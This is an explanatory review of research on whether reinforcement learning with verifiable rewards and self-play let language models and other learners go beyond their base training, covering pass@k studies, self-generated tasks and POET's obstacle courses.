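The Chinese company DeepSeek released the language model DeepSeek-R1-Zero in January 2025. Its name recalls AlphaGo Zero, but DeepSeek left out much less human data. Developers usually train a base model on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage and applied RLVR directly to the base model. The model wrote out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then gave an answer. Simple rules determined the reward. For a mathematics problem, for example, a program compared the final answer with the known one.

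DeepSeek thus trained the model at this stage without worked solutions or human judgements of its reasoning. People still supplied the problems, the reference answers and the instruction to reason before answering. The base model had also learned from an enormous amount of mostly human text, which must have included worked solutions, since they are common in textbooks and on websites. Unlike AlphaGo Zero's network, which began with random values, R1-Zero's had already learned from human writing how to set out an argument.

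R1-Zero did very well on contest mathematics, although its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. Many researchers concluded that RLVR could teach a model new ways of reasoning, such as checking and revising its own work. But the base model may have already learned these from human text, in which case the reward only made them more frequent. Researchers compare models before and after RLVR to find out. These comparisons test whether starting from human text limits later training, but not what a model could learn without that text.

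### One attempt or 256

The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

Researchers average this over all the problems in a test. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is roughly the share of problems the model solves at least once in 256 attempts.

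Suppose a base model has a 2 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test. Its pass@1 is 2 per cent, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99 per cent. Suppose that after training, the model solves 60 per cent of the problems nine times in ten and never solves the rest. Its pass@1 is now 54 per cent and its pass@256 is 60 per cent. The trained model is much better when only one attempt is allowed, but the base model overtakes it at 46 attempts, and within 256 attempts it is likely to solve nearly all the problems that the trained model never solves.

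### Base models that overtake their trained versions

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. For mathematics, they compared base models with versions that other researchers had trained by RLVR without worked solutions, as DeepSeek had done with R1-Zero. Most of the models came from Alibaba's open Qwen2.5 family and had 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. They also tested Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters. The six tests ranged from school word problems to the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students.

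The trained models did better on the first attempt, but the base models overtook them on every test when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which contains university-level problems in mathematics and science, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. The researchers also tested two trained models known for high AIME scores. These started up to nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind them as the number of attempts grew.

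Yue and colleagues report the same pattern for writing code and for problems with images. Most of those comparisons started with models already trained on worked examples, because RLVR tends to be unstable on a pure base model in these areas. They therefore show what RLVR adds to such models rather than to a pure base model like the one R1-Zero started from.

The researchers also measured how likely the base models were to produce the trained models' answers, and concluded that the base models could already have written them. They argue that RLVR makes good answers more frequent but loses some rare ones. Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model to imitate a stronger model's written answers, did let models solve problems that their base models could not, but the new reasoning came from the stronger model.

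A language model gives every text some probability, so the claim can only apply to realistic numbers of attempts, as Yue and colleagues accept. They also limit it to current methods, and suggest that longer training or repeated interaction with an environment might achieve more.

### Right answers from faulty reasoning

Every answer to an AIME problem is a whole number from 0 to 999. Random guessing would give a pass@256 of about 23 per cent and a pass@1,024 of about 64 per cent. A model that can rule out some of the numbers would do better, so lucky guesses could account for much of a high pass@k.

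To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that a model solved in fewer than 5 per cent of its attempts. Among the school word problems, the base model had solved 25 of these, and for 24 it had produced at least one correct chain of thought. On AIME 2024, it had done so for five of six, excluding a seventh that was too unclear to judge. The trained models did no better, with 23 of 25 and four of six. Luck therefore explains few of the base model's successes in this sample, though the sample includes only six AIME problems.

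In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. They had too many chains of thought to read themselves, so they used another language model as the judge and checked its reliability by hand. They then compared the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model with a version trained with DAPO, a reinforcement learning method. The trained model scored higher on CoT-Pass@K at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

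Their theory explains how a reward for answers can improve reasoning. In Go, as they point out, every move is valid once the simulator has the rules, so a program can't win through an illegal move. A mathematical argument can contain an invalid step and still end in the right number, and a verifier that checks only the number will reward it. But correct reasoning leads to the right answer more often. Let α be the chance of a right answer after correct reasoning, β the chance after faulty reasoning, and p_c the share of attempts with correct reasoning. Under Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the others in its group, the average learning signal is

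(1 − p_c)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning, and

−p_c(α − β)/σ for faulty reasoning,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose α is 0.9, β is 0.2 and only a tenth of the attempts contain correct reasoning. The signal is then about +1.42 for correct reasoning and −0.16 for faulty reasoning. Training favours correct reasoning even though two-thirds of the rewarded answers come from faulty reasoning.

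This calculation is consistent with Yue and colleagues' view that RLVR makes existing correct reasoning more frequent. It also assumes that each group contains both successes and failures, so it can't explain how a model would learn to solve a problem it always fails.

The measured lead at 1,024 attempts is better evidence against their view, but it comes from a single pair of models, and the judge may favor a trained model's tidier style. Yue and colleagues also found base models catching up on coding, which lucky guesses cannot explain because a program will hardly ever pass all its tests by chance. Wen and colleagues point to another study in which a trained model kept its lead on a newer coding test.

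### Problems gained and problems lost

Pass@256 is an average over problems, so it can fall even when a model learns to solve new ones, for example if training makes 50 problems solvable and 80 others unsolvable. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, therefore followed each problem separately. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 7,500 competition problems, going through the set 20 times and sampling eight attempts at each problem each time. At several stages, they gave the model 256 attempts at each problem in three other tests.

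Before training, the model solved 711 of the test problems at least once and failed every attempt on the other 265. After two passes through the training set, it solved 70 of those 265. After 20 passes, it solved only 38 of them and no longer solved 152 of the 711, so the total fell from 711 to 597.

Chen and colleagues blame the losses on what they call overtraining. If a model solves a problem in one of eight attempts, its estimated chance of success per attempt is 1/8, which puts pass@256 so close to 100 per cent that more practice cannot noticeably raise it. But with more practice, the correct solution the model already produces most often gets rewarded most often and becomes more common still. Other methods become rarer, although one of them may be the only way to solve some harder problem.

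Much of standard training goes to problems of this kind. Problems that the model solved in at least seven of its eight attempts made up 16 per cent of the training at the start and 64 per cent by the end. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass, average accuracy on two of the harder tests rose only from 37.3 to 37.7 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 75.2 to 70.6 per cent.

The gains are less certain than the losses. Of the 70 newly solved problems, 43 had only one correct answer in 256 attempts. If a model has a tiny chance of solving a problem, it can easily produce no correct answers in one set of attempts and one in the next without having changed. Chen and colleagues calculated that, given five correct answers in total, an unchanged model would have about a 3 per cent chance of producing them all in the later set. Only three of the 70 problems had that many correct answers.

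Choosing the 265 problems because the model had failed them also makes some apparent gains inevitable. The same effect inflates the losses, but the evidence for real losses is stronger, because the model had answered 91 of the 152 lost problems correctly at least twice before training, and 32 at least five times. A second set of 256 attempts by the untrained model would show how many gains and losses to expect from chance alone.

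In another experiment, Chen and colleagues trained the model only on problems that it had just failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. A group of failures gives no signal under GRPO, but the researchers used a different rule, which gives each wrong answer a reward of −1 whatever the other attempts achieved. Training then makes those wrong answers less likely and leaves more probability for everything else, including any correct solution. The model could also already solve some of these problems, given enough attempts. A problem that it has an even chance of solving within 256 attempts will still produce eight failures in a row 98 per cent of the time.

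Bayesian Boundary Gating, a method based on this idea, gives most weight to problems the model rarely solves and no weight to those it already solves in at least half its attempts. The table shows pass@256 as a percentage. The ordinary training used REINFORCE, a standard algorithm.

| Test | Base model | Ordinary RLVR | Boundary gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 96.2 | 92.0 | 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 78.5 | 68.7 | 78.5 |
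| MinervaMath | 80.9 | 72.4 | 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 53.3 | 50.0 | 63.3 |

On the first three tests, the model trained with this method could solve about as many problems as the base model, and its first attempts were more accurate. Only AIME 2025 shows a clear gain, which amounts to three of the test's 30 problems in a single training run. The experiment is good evidence that RLVR need not reduce the variety of a model's solutions, but weaker evidence that RLVR lets a model solve problems the base model could not.

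### Longer training and help from a teacher

Liu, Diao and colleagues (*ProRL*, 2025) suspected that earlier experiments had stopped before real exploration could begin and had covered only a single domain, such as mathematics. They trained for longer under careful controls, and report that the model developed new patterns of reasoning and extended the range of problems it could solve. According to Wen and colleagues, the ProRL team also acknowledged some loss in pass@k.

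Chen and colleagues' results suggest that longer training isn't enough by itself, since 20 passes over the same problems reduced what their model could solve. More steps probably help only if the model keeps training on problems it hasn't yet mastered.

Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, chose problems with this in mind. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in three rounds. At the start of each round, they sampled 256 attempts at every training problem to find out how many the model needed to solve it. Another language model, the teacher, then wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near the limit of what the model could solve, and the model learned to imitate them. Finally, the researchers trained the model with ordinary GRPO on problems in a suitable range of difficulty.

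Average pass@256 on three mathematics tests rose 9.8 percentage points above that of the base models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The base models had failed in 538 cases, counting each problem once for each model. Training made 226 of these solvable, while only 38 cases that the base models had solved became unsolvable. This balance of gains and losses is much better than the one Chen and colleagues saw under standard training.

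The teacher makes the result hard to interpret. It supplied only a few dozen worked solutions per round, but these showed the model how to solve exactly the kind of problem from which it could not otherwise learn. Cai and colleagues compared the base models with ordinary RLVR and with their full method, but not with a version that studied the teacher's solutions and then stopped, so one can't tell how much reinforcement learning contributed. Their result is evidence that a model can get past the limits of its base with a little outside help, which fits what Yue and colleagues found for distillation.

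Some of the starting scores also look too low. Wen and colleagues considered one of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, powerful enough to judge other models' reasoning. Yet in these tests it solved no AIME 2024 problem on its first attempt and only 16.7 per cent within 256 attempts, while the older Qwen2.5-7B base model solved 40 per cent. The scoring may have cut off long answers or rejected their format. If so, part of the improvement could come from learning to present answers properly. Similarly, in Chen and colleagues' own work, the base model's scores rose on every test once they accepted a correct answer wherever the model had marked it.

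The size of the gain is uncertain too. In a more detailed table in the same paper, three of the trained models' scores are ten points lower than in the main results, which would reduce the average gain from 9.8 points to about 7.8.

### New combinations of old skills

A model can also learn to solve long problems by getting better at each step. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, tested this with four artificial systems of algebra that were unlikely to have appeared in the human text used to train the models. In one of them, the letters a to g stand for the digits 0 to 6 in base 7, and the model has to combine movements along a line. "Forward ad" means 3 steps forward and "back ef" means 33 steps back. The total is 30 steps back, which the model must write as "back ec".

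The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models only on single operations, then tested them on problems that required two to five. Before training, the models had failed some of these problems in all 128 attempts. After training, they solved 22.6 per cent of those problems at least one time in eight, and their average success rate on that 22.6 per cent was about 60 per cent. One lucky answer could not produce a change that large, so this is stronger evidence that the models learned to solve new problems than the single successes that Chen and colleagues mostly recorded.

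As with a ten-step proof, getting better at each step makes a model much more likely to complete the whole problem, because the success rates multiply. The models' success on whole problems correlated with the product of their success rates on the separate steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

The models acquired a new ability if we judge by the problems they can solve, but not by the steps they use. At first they could not, in practice, solve five-step problems. Later they solved them easily, using operations they had practised one at a time. This is exploration in Boden's sense, though exploration can greatly extend what a model can do. A long proof may also consist entirely of familiar steps, and few people would call it unoriginal for that reason.

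Wang and colleagues also found that Llama and Gemma models improved most where they had been weak but got worse at some operations they had previously done well, while Qwen models lost very little. RLVR raises the average reward, so a model can lose a skill if its gains elsewhere are larger.

### Features that emerge during training

Another way to look for something new is to inspect the network, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) does with small Qwen models. The researchers divided the training problems by how often the base model solved them in eight attempts, and trained separate models on the easy, medium and hard ones. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to represent activations as combinations of a few features from a large set. They scored each feature by how strongly and selectively it responded to words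 associated with reasoning.

A feature counted as emerging if its score rose strongly with problems of one difficulty level and stayed flat or fell with the other two. Easy problems produced five such features, medium ones four and hard ones 35. But the models' performance doesn't suggest that hard problems teach a model to reason in new ways. Medium problems helped most, and training on hard ones alone gave worse results than training on the full set. Hard problems also often weakened existing reasoning features and strengthened superficial ones, such as features that respond to the letters naming points in a geometry problem.

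The features may not be new to the model, either. The autoencoder learned its features from a model that had already gone through RLVR, and a feature can be weakly present in the base model before training strengthens it. The counts show that different problems change a network in different ways, but they can't show whether the trained network contains anything the base model lacked.

The same study gives a reason why hard problems do harm. In one example, the model answered a geometry question with "40" and no reasoning, and earned the full reward because 40 was correct. Wen and colleagues' calculation assumes that the model sometimes reasons correctly. On the hardest problems it may never do so, and then the verifier can reward only lucky answers. When the researchers trained models on one hard problem at a time, some improved on other problems, but many got much worse and a few fell below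 the base model.

The researchers made hard problems more useful by giving the model the answer, hiding one of the numbers in the question and asking for that number. Training on these versions instead of the originals raised accuracy on Minerva from 15.8 to 26.5 per cent, slightly above the result for the full training set. The model needed problems that it could sometimes solve by sound reasoning, much as the Generals.io agent needed its opponent's base moved closer.

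### Why the answers differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of test. The base model in Chen and colleagues' study already solved 96.2 per cent of MATH-500 within 256 attempts, so there were few problems left that training could teach it to solve. On a very hard test, 256 attempts may be too few to show a loss. Chen and colleagues offer this as the reason some trained models stay ahead on the AIME up to 256 attempts, while Yue and colleagues saw a decline at 1,024. The same training can therefore look like an expansion or a contraction, depending on how many attempts the researchers sample.

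The effect of RLVR also depends on the subject. Human text contains a lot of contest mathematics, so a base model probably has many ways of solving such problems, and more can be lost when RLVR narrows them. Wang and colleagues invented algebras that don't appear in human text. On these, the base models had few methods to lose, and training helped a lot. Wen and colleagues mention another study that found the usual pattern in mathematics but a different one in complex puzzles.

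The effect of model size is harder to judge because almost no one has varied it widely enough. RLVR takes a lot of compute, and Wen and colleagues note that most studies use models of up to 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero's base model had 671 billion. A larger base model may already solve so many problems that training can add few new ones. But it may also have more skills for training to combine, and be right often enough on hard problems to learn from them. The experiments on small models don't show which effect is greater.

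These experiments are an even less certain guide to the leading commercial systems. Developers train those systems on far more problems, and increasingly on long tasks in which the model uses tools and sees the results, as Yue and colleagues recommended. Outside researchers can't repeat the pass@k comparison on most of them, because the companies don't release the base models.

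## Experiments on language models that set their own tasks

RLVR depends on people to keep supplying problems, and harder ones as the model improves. In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write its own problems, to try to match their difficulty to its current ability, as self-play does in Go.

### How Absolute Zero works

A single language model proposes tasks and solves them, and a Python interpreter checks both. Every task involves a program, an input and the output that the program returns for that input. Each round of training has four steps:

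1. The model reads a few of its earlier tasks and writes a different program, together with an input.
2. Python runs the program. The system discards it if it crashes, uses a banned package or gives different outputs on two runs. Otherwise Python's output completes the task, so the correct answer doesn't depend on the model's opinion.
3. The model receives part of the task and tries to supply the rest, and Python checks its answer.
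4. Training adjusts the model using one reward for proposing and another for solving.

In a deduction task, the model sees a program and an input and predicts the output. In an abduction task, it sees a program and an output and looks for an input that would produce that output. In an induction task, it sees some input-output pairs and a short description and writes a program, which must also work on pairs the model hasn't seen. To propose an induction task, the model takes an earlier program and writes new inputs for it.

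In one abduction task that the model proposed, a program takes a list of numbers and a target. It computes the list's running totals, looks for two that differ by the target, and returns the earlier one. The solver had to find an input that made the program return 1. It first tried the list 1, 2 with a target of 1, but the totals are 1 and 3, which differ by 2. After several more failures it tried 2, −1, 1 with the same target. The totals are then 2, 1 and 2, and the last exceeds the second by 1, so the program returns 1. The proposer had used a different input, but an answer is correct if running the program on it in Python gives the right output.

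If q is the share of attempts in which the solver succeeds, the proposer's reward is

r = 1 − q if q is between 0 and 1, and r = 0 if q is exactly 0 or 1.

Trivial and impossible tasks therefore earn no reward. The formula gives the highest reward to the hardest tasks that the solver ever gets right, although Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most. A task the solver gets right half the time earns 0.5, while one it gets right once in eight attempts earns 0.875.

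### Gains over curated problems

Zhao and colleagues started the process with a single program, which returns its input unchanged. They tested the trained models on ordinary programming and mathematics problems. Their main result is an average score of 50.4, compared with 48.6 for the best similar model trained on problems that people had collected. Those two models had different starting points, so the table compares models that started from the same base.

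| Base model | Before training | Absolute Zero | Best result with curated problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 40.2 | 50.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 46.8 | 48.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0 | 19.2 | 20.5 |

Absolute Zero clearly beats its rival only with the Coder model. That rival had trained only on programming problems and did much worse in mathematics. With the other two models, training on the curated problems worked slightly better. The results show that a model's own tasks can roughly replace tens of thousands of human ones, which is impressive, but they do not show that doing without human tasks makes a model better.

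More surprisingly, the Coder model's average score in mathematics rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on Python tasks. These scores are based on one answer per problem, so they don't show whether the base model could already have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts.

Learning to choose tasks also accounted for only about a fifth of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained the plain Qwen model to solve tasks but only prompted it to propose them, it still scored 45.4.

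### What "zero data" means

In these papers, "zero data" means that nobody adds tasks or answers after the base model's ordinary training. That training, as with R1-Zero's base model, already included a vast amount of human text. One program that Absolute Zero proposed calculates a triangle's area with Heron's formula, which is about two thousand years old. The Python interpreter could check the arithmetic, but the formula must have come from human writing.

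The gains also depend on the base model. Among the Coder models, they rose from 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters to 13.2 points with 14 billion, while the weaker Llama model gained only 3.2. Yang and colleagues note that reducing human supervision means people do less work during training, but the goals, tools and original data may still come from people.

In this respect Absolute Zero resembles the original AlphaGo more than AlphaGo Zero. It can show what a model achieves without further human problems, but not what one would achieve without human knowledge.

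### Who judges the answers

Absolute Zero relies on Python to settle every answer. Other systems have tried to extend the method to questions that no interpreter can settle.

| System | Who sets the tasks | Who judges the answers | What earns the solver a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute Zero | The solver itself | Python | An answer that passes the check |
| R-Zero | A second copy of the base model | The solver, by majority vote | Matching its own most common answer |
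| J-Zero | A second copy of the base model | A third model, which also trains | A high score from the third model |
| LongZero | The solver itself | A program that compares text | Matching an answer fixed in advance |

R-Zero starts with two copies of a base model, a challenger and a solver. As Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *R-Diverse*, the solver answers each of the challenger's questions several times, and the system treats the most common answer as correct. The challenger's reward is highest when half of the answers match the most common one, and it is reduced when the challenger repeats itself within a batch. Training then makes the solver more likely to give the most common answer.

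This method cannot correct a mistake the model makes consistently. Suppose the right answer to a question is 15, and in ten attempts the solver answers 12 five times, 15 three times and something else twice. A Python check would reward the three correct attempts. R-Zero rewards the five wrong ones, so training makes the right answer rarer. The challenger also gets its highest reward for this question, because exactly half of the attempts give the same answer. A badly worded question with no right answer could get the same reward.

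Majority voting can help when the solver's mistakes are scattered, just as a chess model can outplay the people it imitates for that reason. But the solver's attempts all come from one network, so they tend to share the same errors. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that feedback becomes more prone to correlated errors, and easier to exploit, as it relies less on independent evidence.

Open-ended requests, such as requests for advice, have no single correct answer on which attempts could agree. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds a judge, a model that scores each answer between 0 and 1. The solver learns to raise this score, and the challenger learns to find tasks on which the solver scores low. A judge that never changed would limit the solver, because once the judge gave every answer the same score, the scores would no longer show how to improve.

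The judge therefore has to learn too, and training it on its own scores would only reinforce its biases. Chu and colleagues instead use pairs of answers whose order they think they can predict. They assume that the solver's answer is better than the challenger's, since only the solver has practised answering. They also assume that the solver does better when the challenger splits a task into parts, the solver answers each part, and the challenger combines the results. Training raises the judge's score J for the supposedly better answer y⁺ relative to the other answer y⁻, by reducing

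−log σ(J(x, y⁺) − J(x, y⁻)),

where x is the task and σ converts the difference in scores into a probability.

J-Zero beat other methods by an average of 4.2 points on tests with checkable answers and 8.0 on open-ended ones. It kept improving for at least ten rounds, while the others declined after two. Freezing the judge gave worse results, which supports the idea that the judge had been limiting improvement.

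The two assumptions are plausible on average, but neither shows whether a particular answer is correct. An answer assembled from parts will often be longer and more orderly than one written in a single attempt, so the judge could learn to give higher scores to long, orderly answers even when their content is wrong. The judge began as Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing model for scoring answers. Such models usually apply standards that developers have derived from human preferences, so human judgement probably entered J-Zero through the judge as well as through the base models.

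In *LONGZERO*, Wan and Chen (2026) wanted to train models to reason about long documents. A model that reads long texts poorly can't be trusted to write one and then mark answers to questions about it, so the model sets the answers before it writes the documents. It first writes a short plan of an imaginary world, with the questions, the answers, the supporting facts and some misleading facts. It then expands the plan into eight long documents. To answer a question about "the founder of the magazine's parent press", for example, the solver has to identify the press in one document and its founder in another.

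A program keeps a question only if the answer still appears in the finished text. The model then attempts the remaining questions several times, and the system keeps those the model gets right on some attempts and wrong on others. For the smaller of two Qwen3 models, fewer than a fifth qualified. Many of the questions the model always got wrong were faulty, for instance because two documents contradicted each other.

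Average scores on five tests of long-document reasoning rose from 54.7 to 57.4 for the smaller model and from 44.6 to 45.7 for the larger. The best alternative that used outside texts reached 56.6 and 45.0, so LongZero led by less than one point in both cases. Each model wrote its training tasks only once, before reinforcement learning began. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether a model can keep setting itself useful tasks as it improves.

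### Why the loops stall

Performance has often fallen after repeated rounds of training. Li and colleagues ran R-Zero on a Qwen3 base model with 4 billion parameters. Its average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 after five.

Li and colleagues blame what they call diversity illusion. R-Zero penalises questions that share wording with others in the same batch, and this penalty fell during training, which suggested that the questions were becoming more varied. But the challenger could reuse questions from earlier rounds, or turn a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same calculation. Li and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4o, compare new questions with the most similar earlier ones. The share it judged equivalent rose from 71 to 84 per cent.

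Their remedy, R-Diverse, stores past questions and compares the methods needed to solve them. It translates each question into a short program, so two puzzles with different stories but the same arithmetic produce similar programs. With this change, the same base model reached 52.6 after five rounds and was still improving. However, GPT-4o still classed over half of the new questions as repeats, and five rounds is a short test. R-Diverse also uses two additional pretrained models to translate and compare questions, so it gets some help from outside the loop.

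Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, looked for an earlier warning. They ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and found that accuracy peaked in the fourth, while four common measures, including the variety of the answers, gave no sign of the coming decline. They then trained a small language model on each round's questions and answers, and measured how much worse it predicted the next round's. If the small model fits the old data exactly, this difference is

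C = KL(new ‖ old) + H(new) − H(old),

where KL is the divergence between the two rounds' data and H is the entropy of each. Wang and colleagues call C the learnable information gain. It reached zero in the third round, one round before accuracy peaked and six before the decline began.

The measure works as a warning in these experiments, but it captures less than its name suggests. Random characters would produce a large C because the small model would find them very hard to predict, even though a model would learn nothing from them. C can also be zero when the new data differ from the old, if an equal drop in variety offsets the difference.

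Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, define learnable information in a way that separates patterns from noise. They consider the shortest description of the data that a learner with limited memory and computing time could give. One part is a model of the patterns, and the rest records what the model fails to predict. Only the model counts as learnable. A string of zeros needs almost nothing in either part, while random characters add only to the second. Useful tasks have patterns that are complicated enough to be worth learning but that the learner can still learn.

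Liu and colleagues point out that when one model proposes tasks, solves them and judges the solutions, all three roles draw on the same pretrained weights. Rearranging the information in those weights creates no new information in the strict mathematical sense. It can still help, because some things are easier to produce than to work out in reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large primes almost instantly but may be unable to recover them from the product. A model can therefore set and check problems that it cannot solve. Liu and colleagues conclude that lasting progress needs this difference in difficulty, a learner whose capacity grows, and new information from outside, such as documents or interactive worlds.

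The argument for outside information is strong for facts, which a model can't learn by reflection alone, but weaker for skills. The rules of Go fit on a page, yet AlphaGo Zero spent 40 days working out their consequences without exhausting them. R-Zero stalled after three rounds of questions that were already mostly repeats. It seems more likely that it searched poorly than that it had nothing left to learn.

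### Starting from random weights

In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data*, Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues (2026) replaced the pretrained model with two small networks that started with random weights, a generator and a learner. The generator writes programs for a universal Turing machine, a simple computer that could carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Each program prints a series of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255), and the learner learns to predict each byte from those before it. For example, the program `+[.++]` sets a number to 1, then repeatedly prints it and adds 2, so its output starts 1, 3, 5, 7.

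The generator needs a reward for useful programs. Rewarding difficulty alone won't work, because a program can print random bytes, which are unpredictable. Cowsik and colleagues instead compare how the learner's adjustable values would change if it trained on the new output with how they have changed over the second half of training so far. The reward is high when both changes are large and lie along the same line. Random bytes should score poorly because their effects don't add up over time, and so should patterns the learner has already mastered, because they cause almost no change.

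By round 512, the generator had written programs that print Fibonacci-like sequences, in which each number is the sum of the previous two (sums wrap around to 0 after 255). Cowsik and colleagues found no such program among 164 million they generated by choosing instructions at random.

They then tested the learner on text, images, speech, music, DNA and computer code, none of which had appeared in its training. Its prediction error, or loss, fell smoothly as they spent more computing power C, following

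L(C) = E + A·C^(−α).

E is the level that the loss approaches, and α determines how fast it does so. For web text, α was 0.123, so ten times as much computing removes about a quarter of the loss above E. That is at least as fast as the rates other researchers have reported for models trained on text. But it describes progress towards E, which is higher for a learner that never sees facts about the world.

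The learner also remains much worse at predicting text than an ordinary language model. Guessing among 256 equally likely bytes gives a loss of 8 bits per byte. With a million parameters, the self-taught learners averaged 5.34 bits on web text, and learners trained on random programs averaged 7.75. Claude Shannon estimated the figure for English at about 4 bits per letter using only letter frequencies, and about 1 bit using the full context. The comparison is rough because web text also contains capitals and punctuation, but a table of letter frequencies would probably have beaten these small learners. Cowsik and colleagues also trained larger learners, though none with more than 25 million parameters.

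Self-play was more useful as preparation. Learners that began with self-play needed 320 million bytes of real audio to finish training, while learners that started from random weights needed 496 million. For images, the figures were 421 million and 588 million bytes. These figures do not include the self-play itself. By the end of training, the difference in loss had narrowed considerably.

Cowsik and colleagues explain the results by distinguishing structure that many kinds of data share, such as repetition and nesting, from facts about a particular world. Self-play can teach the shared structure without human data, but a learner has to get facts such as the capital of France or the spelling of a word from the world or from someone's record of it.

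Some human influence remained. The researchers chose training settings partly by checking the loss on real text and DNA, although the networks never trained on either. They also gave the generator ten shortcuts for combinations of instructions common in human-written programs.

### A space of everything computable

The rules of Go fix a space in advance that excludes a great deal. Cowsik and colleagues' system also had a fixed task space, meaning all the tasks that its way of describing tasks can express. But a universal Turing machine with unlimited time and memory can produce anything that a computer could, so the fact that the space is fixed does not identify anything computable that the system could never reach. The same is true of Absolute Zero, which uses Python, because Python can also express any computation.

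On Boden's definition, such a system can only explore, because no computable idea was ever impossible for it. The same would be true of a person if a computer could in principle reproduce everything that people write. The definition would then rule out transformation for everyone, so it couldn't help us compare people with machines. It makes more sense to ask which parts of the space a learner can find in a realistic time. In Wiggins's terms, this is a question about the learner's technique, T, rather than the rules of the space, R.

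Real machines also run out of time and memory, so Cowsik and colleagues limited how long each program could run and how much it could print. Within those limits, the learner's loss on text depended heavily on the reward. The loss was 5.34 bits per byte with the original reward. Rewarding the learner's immediate improvement instead raised it to 7.40, and reversing the sign of the original reward raised it to 10.62, which is worse than random guessing. The generator could write the same programs in all three cases, and only the researchers could change the reward.

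## Experiments on learners that generate their own environments

The self-taught systems discussed so far write questions, programs or strings of data. Other systems generate simulated environments, such as obstacle courses and mazes, in which a learner has to move and act. A program keeps changing the environment as the learner trains, whereas AlphaGo Zero always played on the same board.

### Obstacle courses and their walkers

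*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (Wang, Lehman and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that invents obstacle courses and trains simulated walkers to cross them. Each walker is a flat, two-legged figure with four motorised joints and ten sensors that measure the distance to the ground around it. A small neural network with random starting values controls the walker, and nobody shows it how to walk. The walker earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting or straining its motors, and loses 100 if it falls, which ends the attempt. It solves a course by reaching the far end with a score of at least 230.

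POET describes each course with eight numbers, which are the course's encoding. They give the smallest and largest stump height, gap width and step height, the number of steps, and the roughness of the ground. The program picks the actual obstacles at random from these ranges. It begins with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

1. It makes new courses by changing some of the numbers in an existing one, for instance by raising the limit on stump height by 0.2. Only a course whose own walker already scores 200 or more can produce new ones. A new course starts with a copy of its parent's walker, and POET keeps the course only if that walker scores between 50 and 300 on it. This removes courses that are hopeless or already easy. Among the rest, POET gives priority to those least like earlier courses.
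2. It trains every walker on its own course. Each training step tries 512 slightly altered copies of the network and moves the network towards the alterations that scored well, a method called evolution strategies.
3. At regular intervals it tries each walker on the other courses. If a visitor does better than the resident, either immediately or after one step of training, a copy of the visitor takes over.

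POET keeps up to 20 courses active and retires the oldest to make room.

The third operation, transfer, can help in ways a designer would be unlikely to plan. In one run, a walker on flat ground learned to shuffle in a crouch. POET then made a new course by adding small stumps, and the walker there started with the same crouch and kept tripping. Over several hundred rounds, it learned to stand up and jump. POET copied this upright walker back to the flat course, where it eventually scored 349. When Wang and colleagues trained the crouching walker for equally long without transfer, it scored 309. In runs without transfer, POET never solved a course in the hardest of the researchers' three classes.

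### Training directly on the hard courses

Wang and colleagues tested whether the walkers needed this history by training new walkers from scratch, with the same algorithm, on five difficult courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6, where 230 counts as success. The new walkers had learned to stop in front of the first serious obstacle. A walker loses almost no points by standing still but loses 100 for a failed jump, so small improvements never led the new walkers past the obstacle.

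A second test trained the walkers on a sequence of courses that began on flat ground and raised the obstacles step by step towards the target course. This often worked for targets in the easiest class, but it fell well short in the two harder ones. POET had followed many sequences at once and moved walkers between them, so its walkers picked up some skills that a single planned sequence did not teach.

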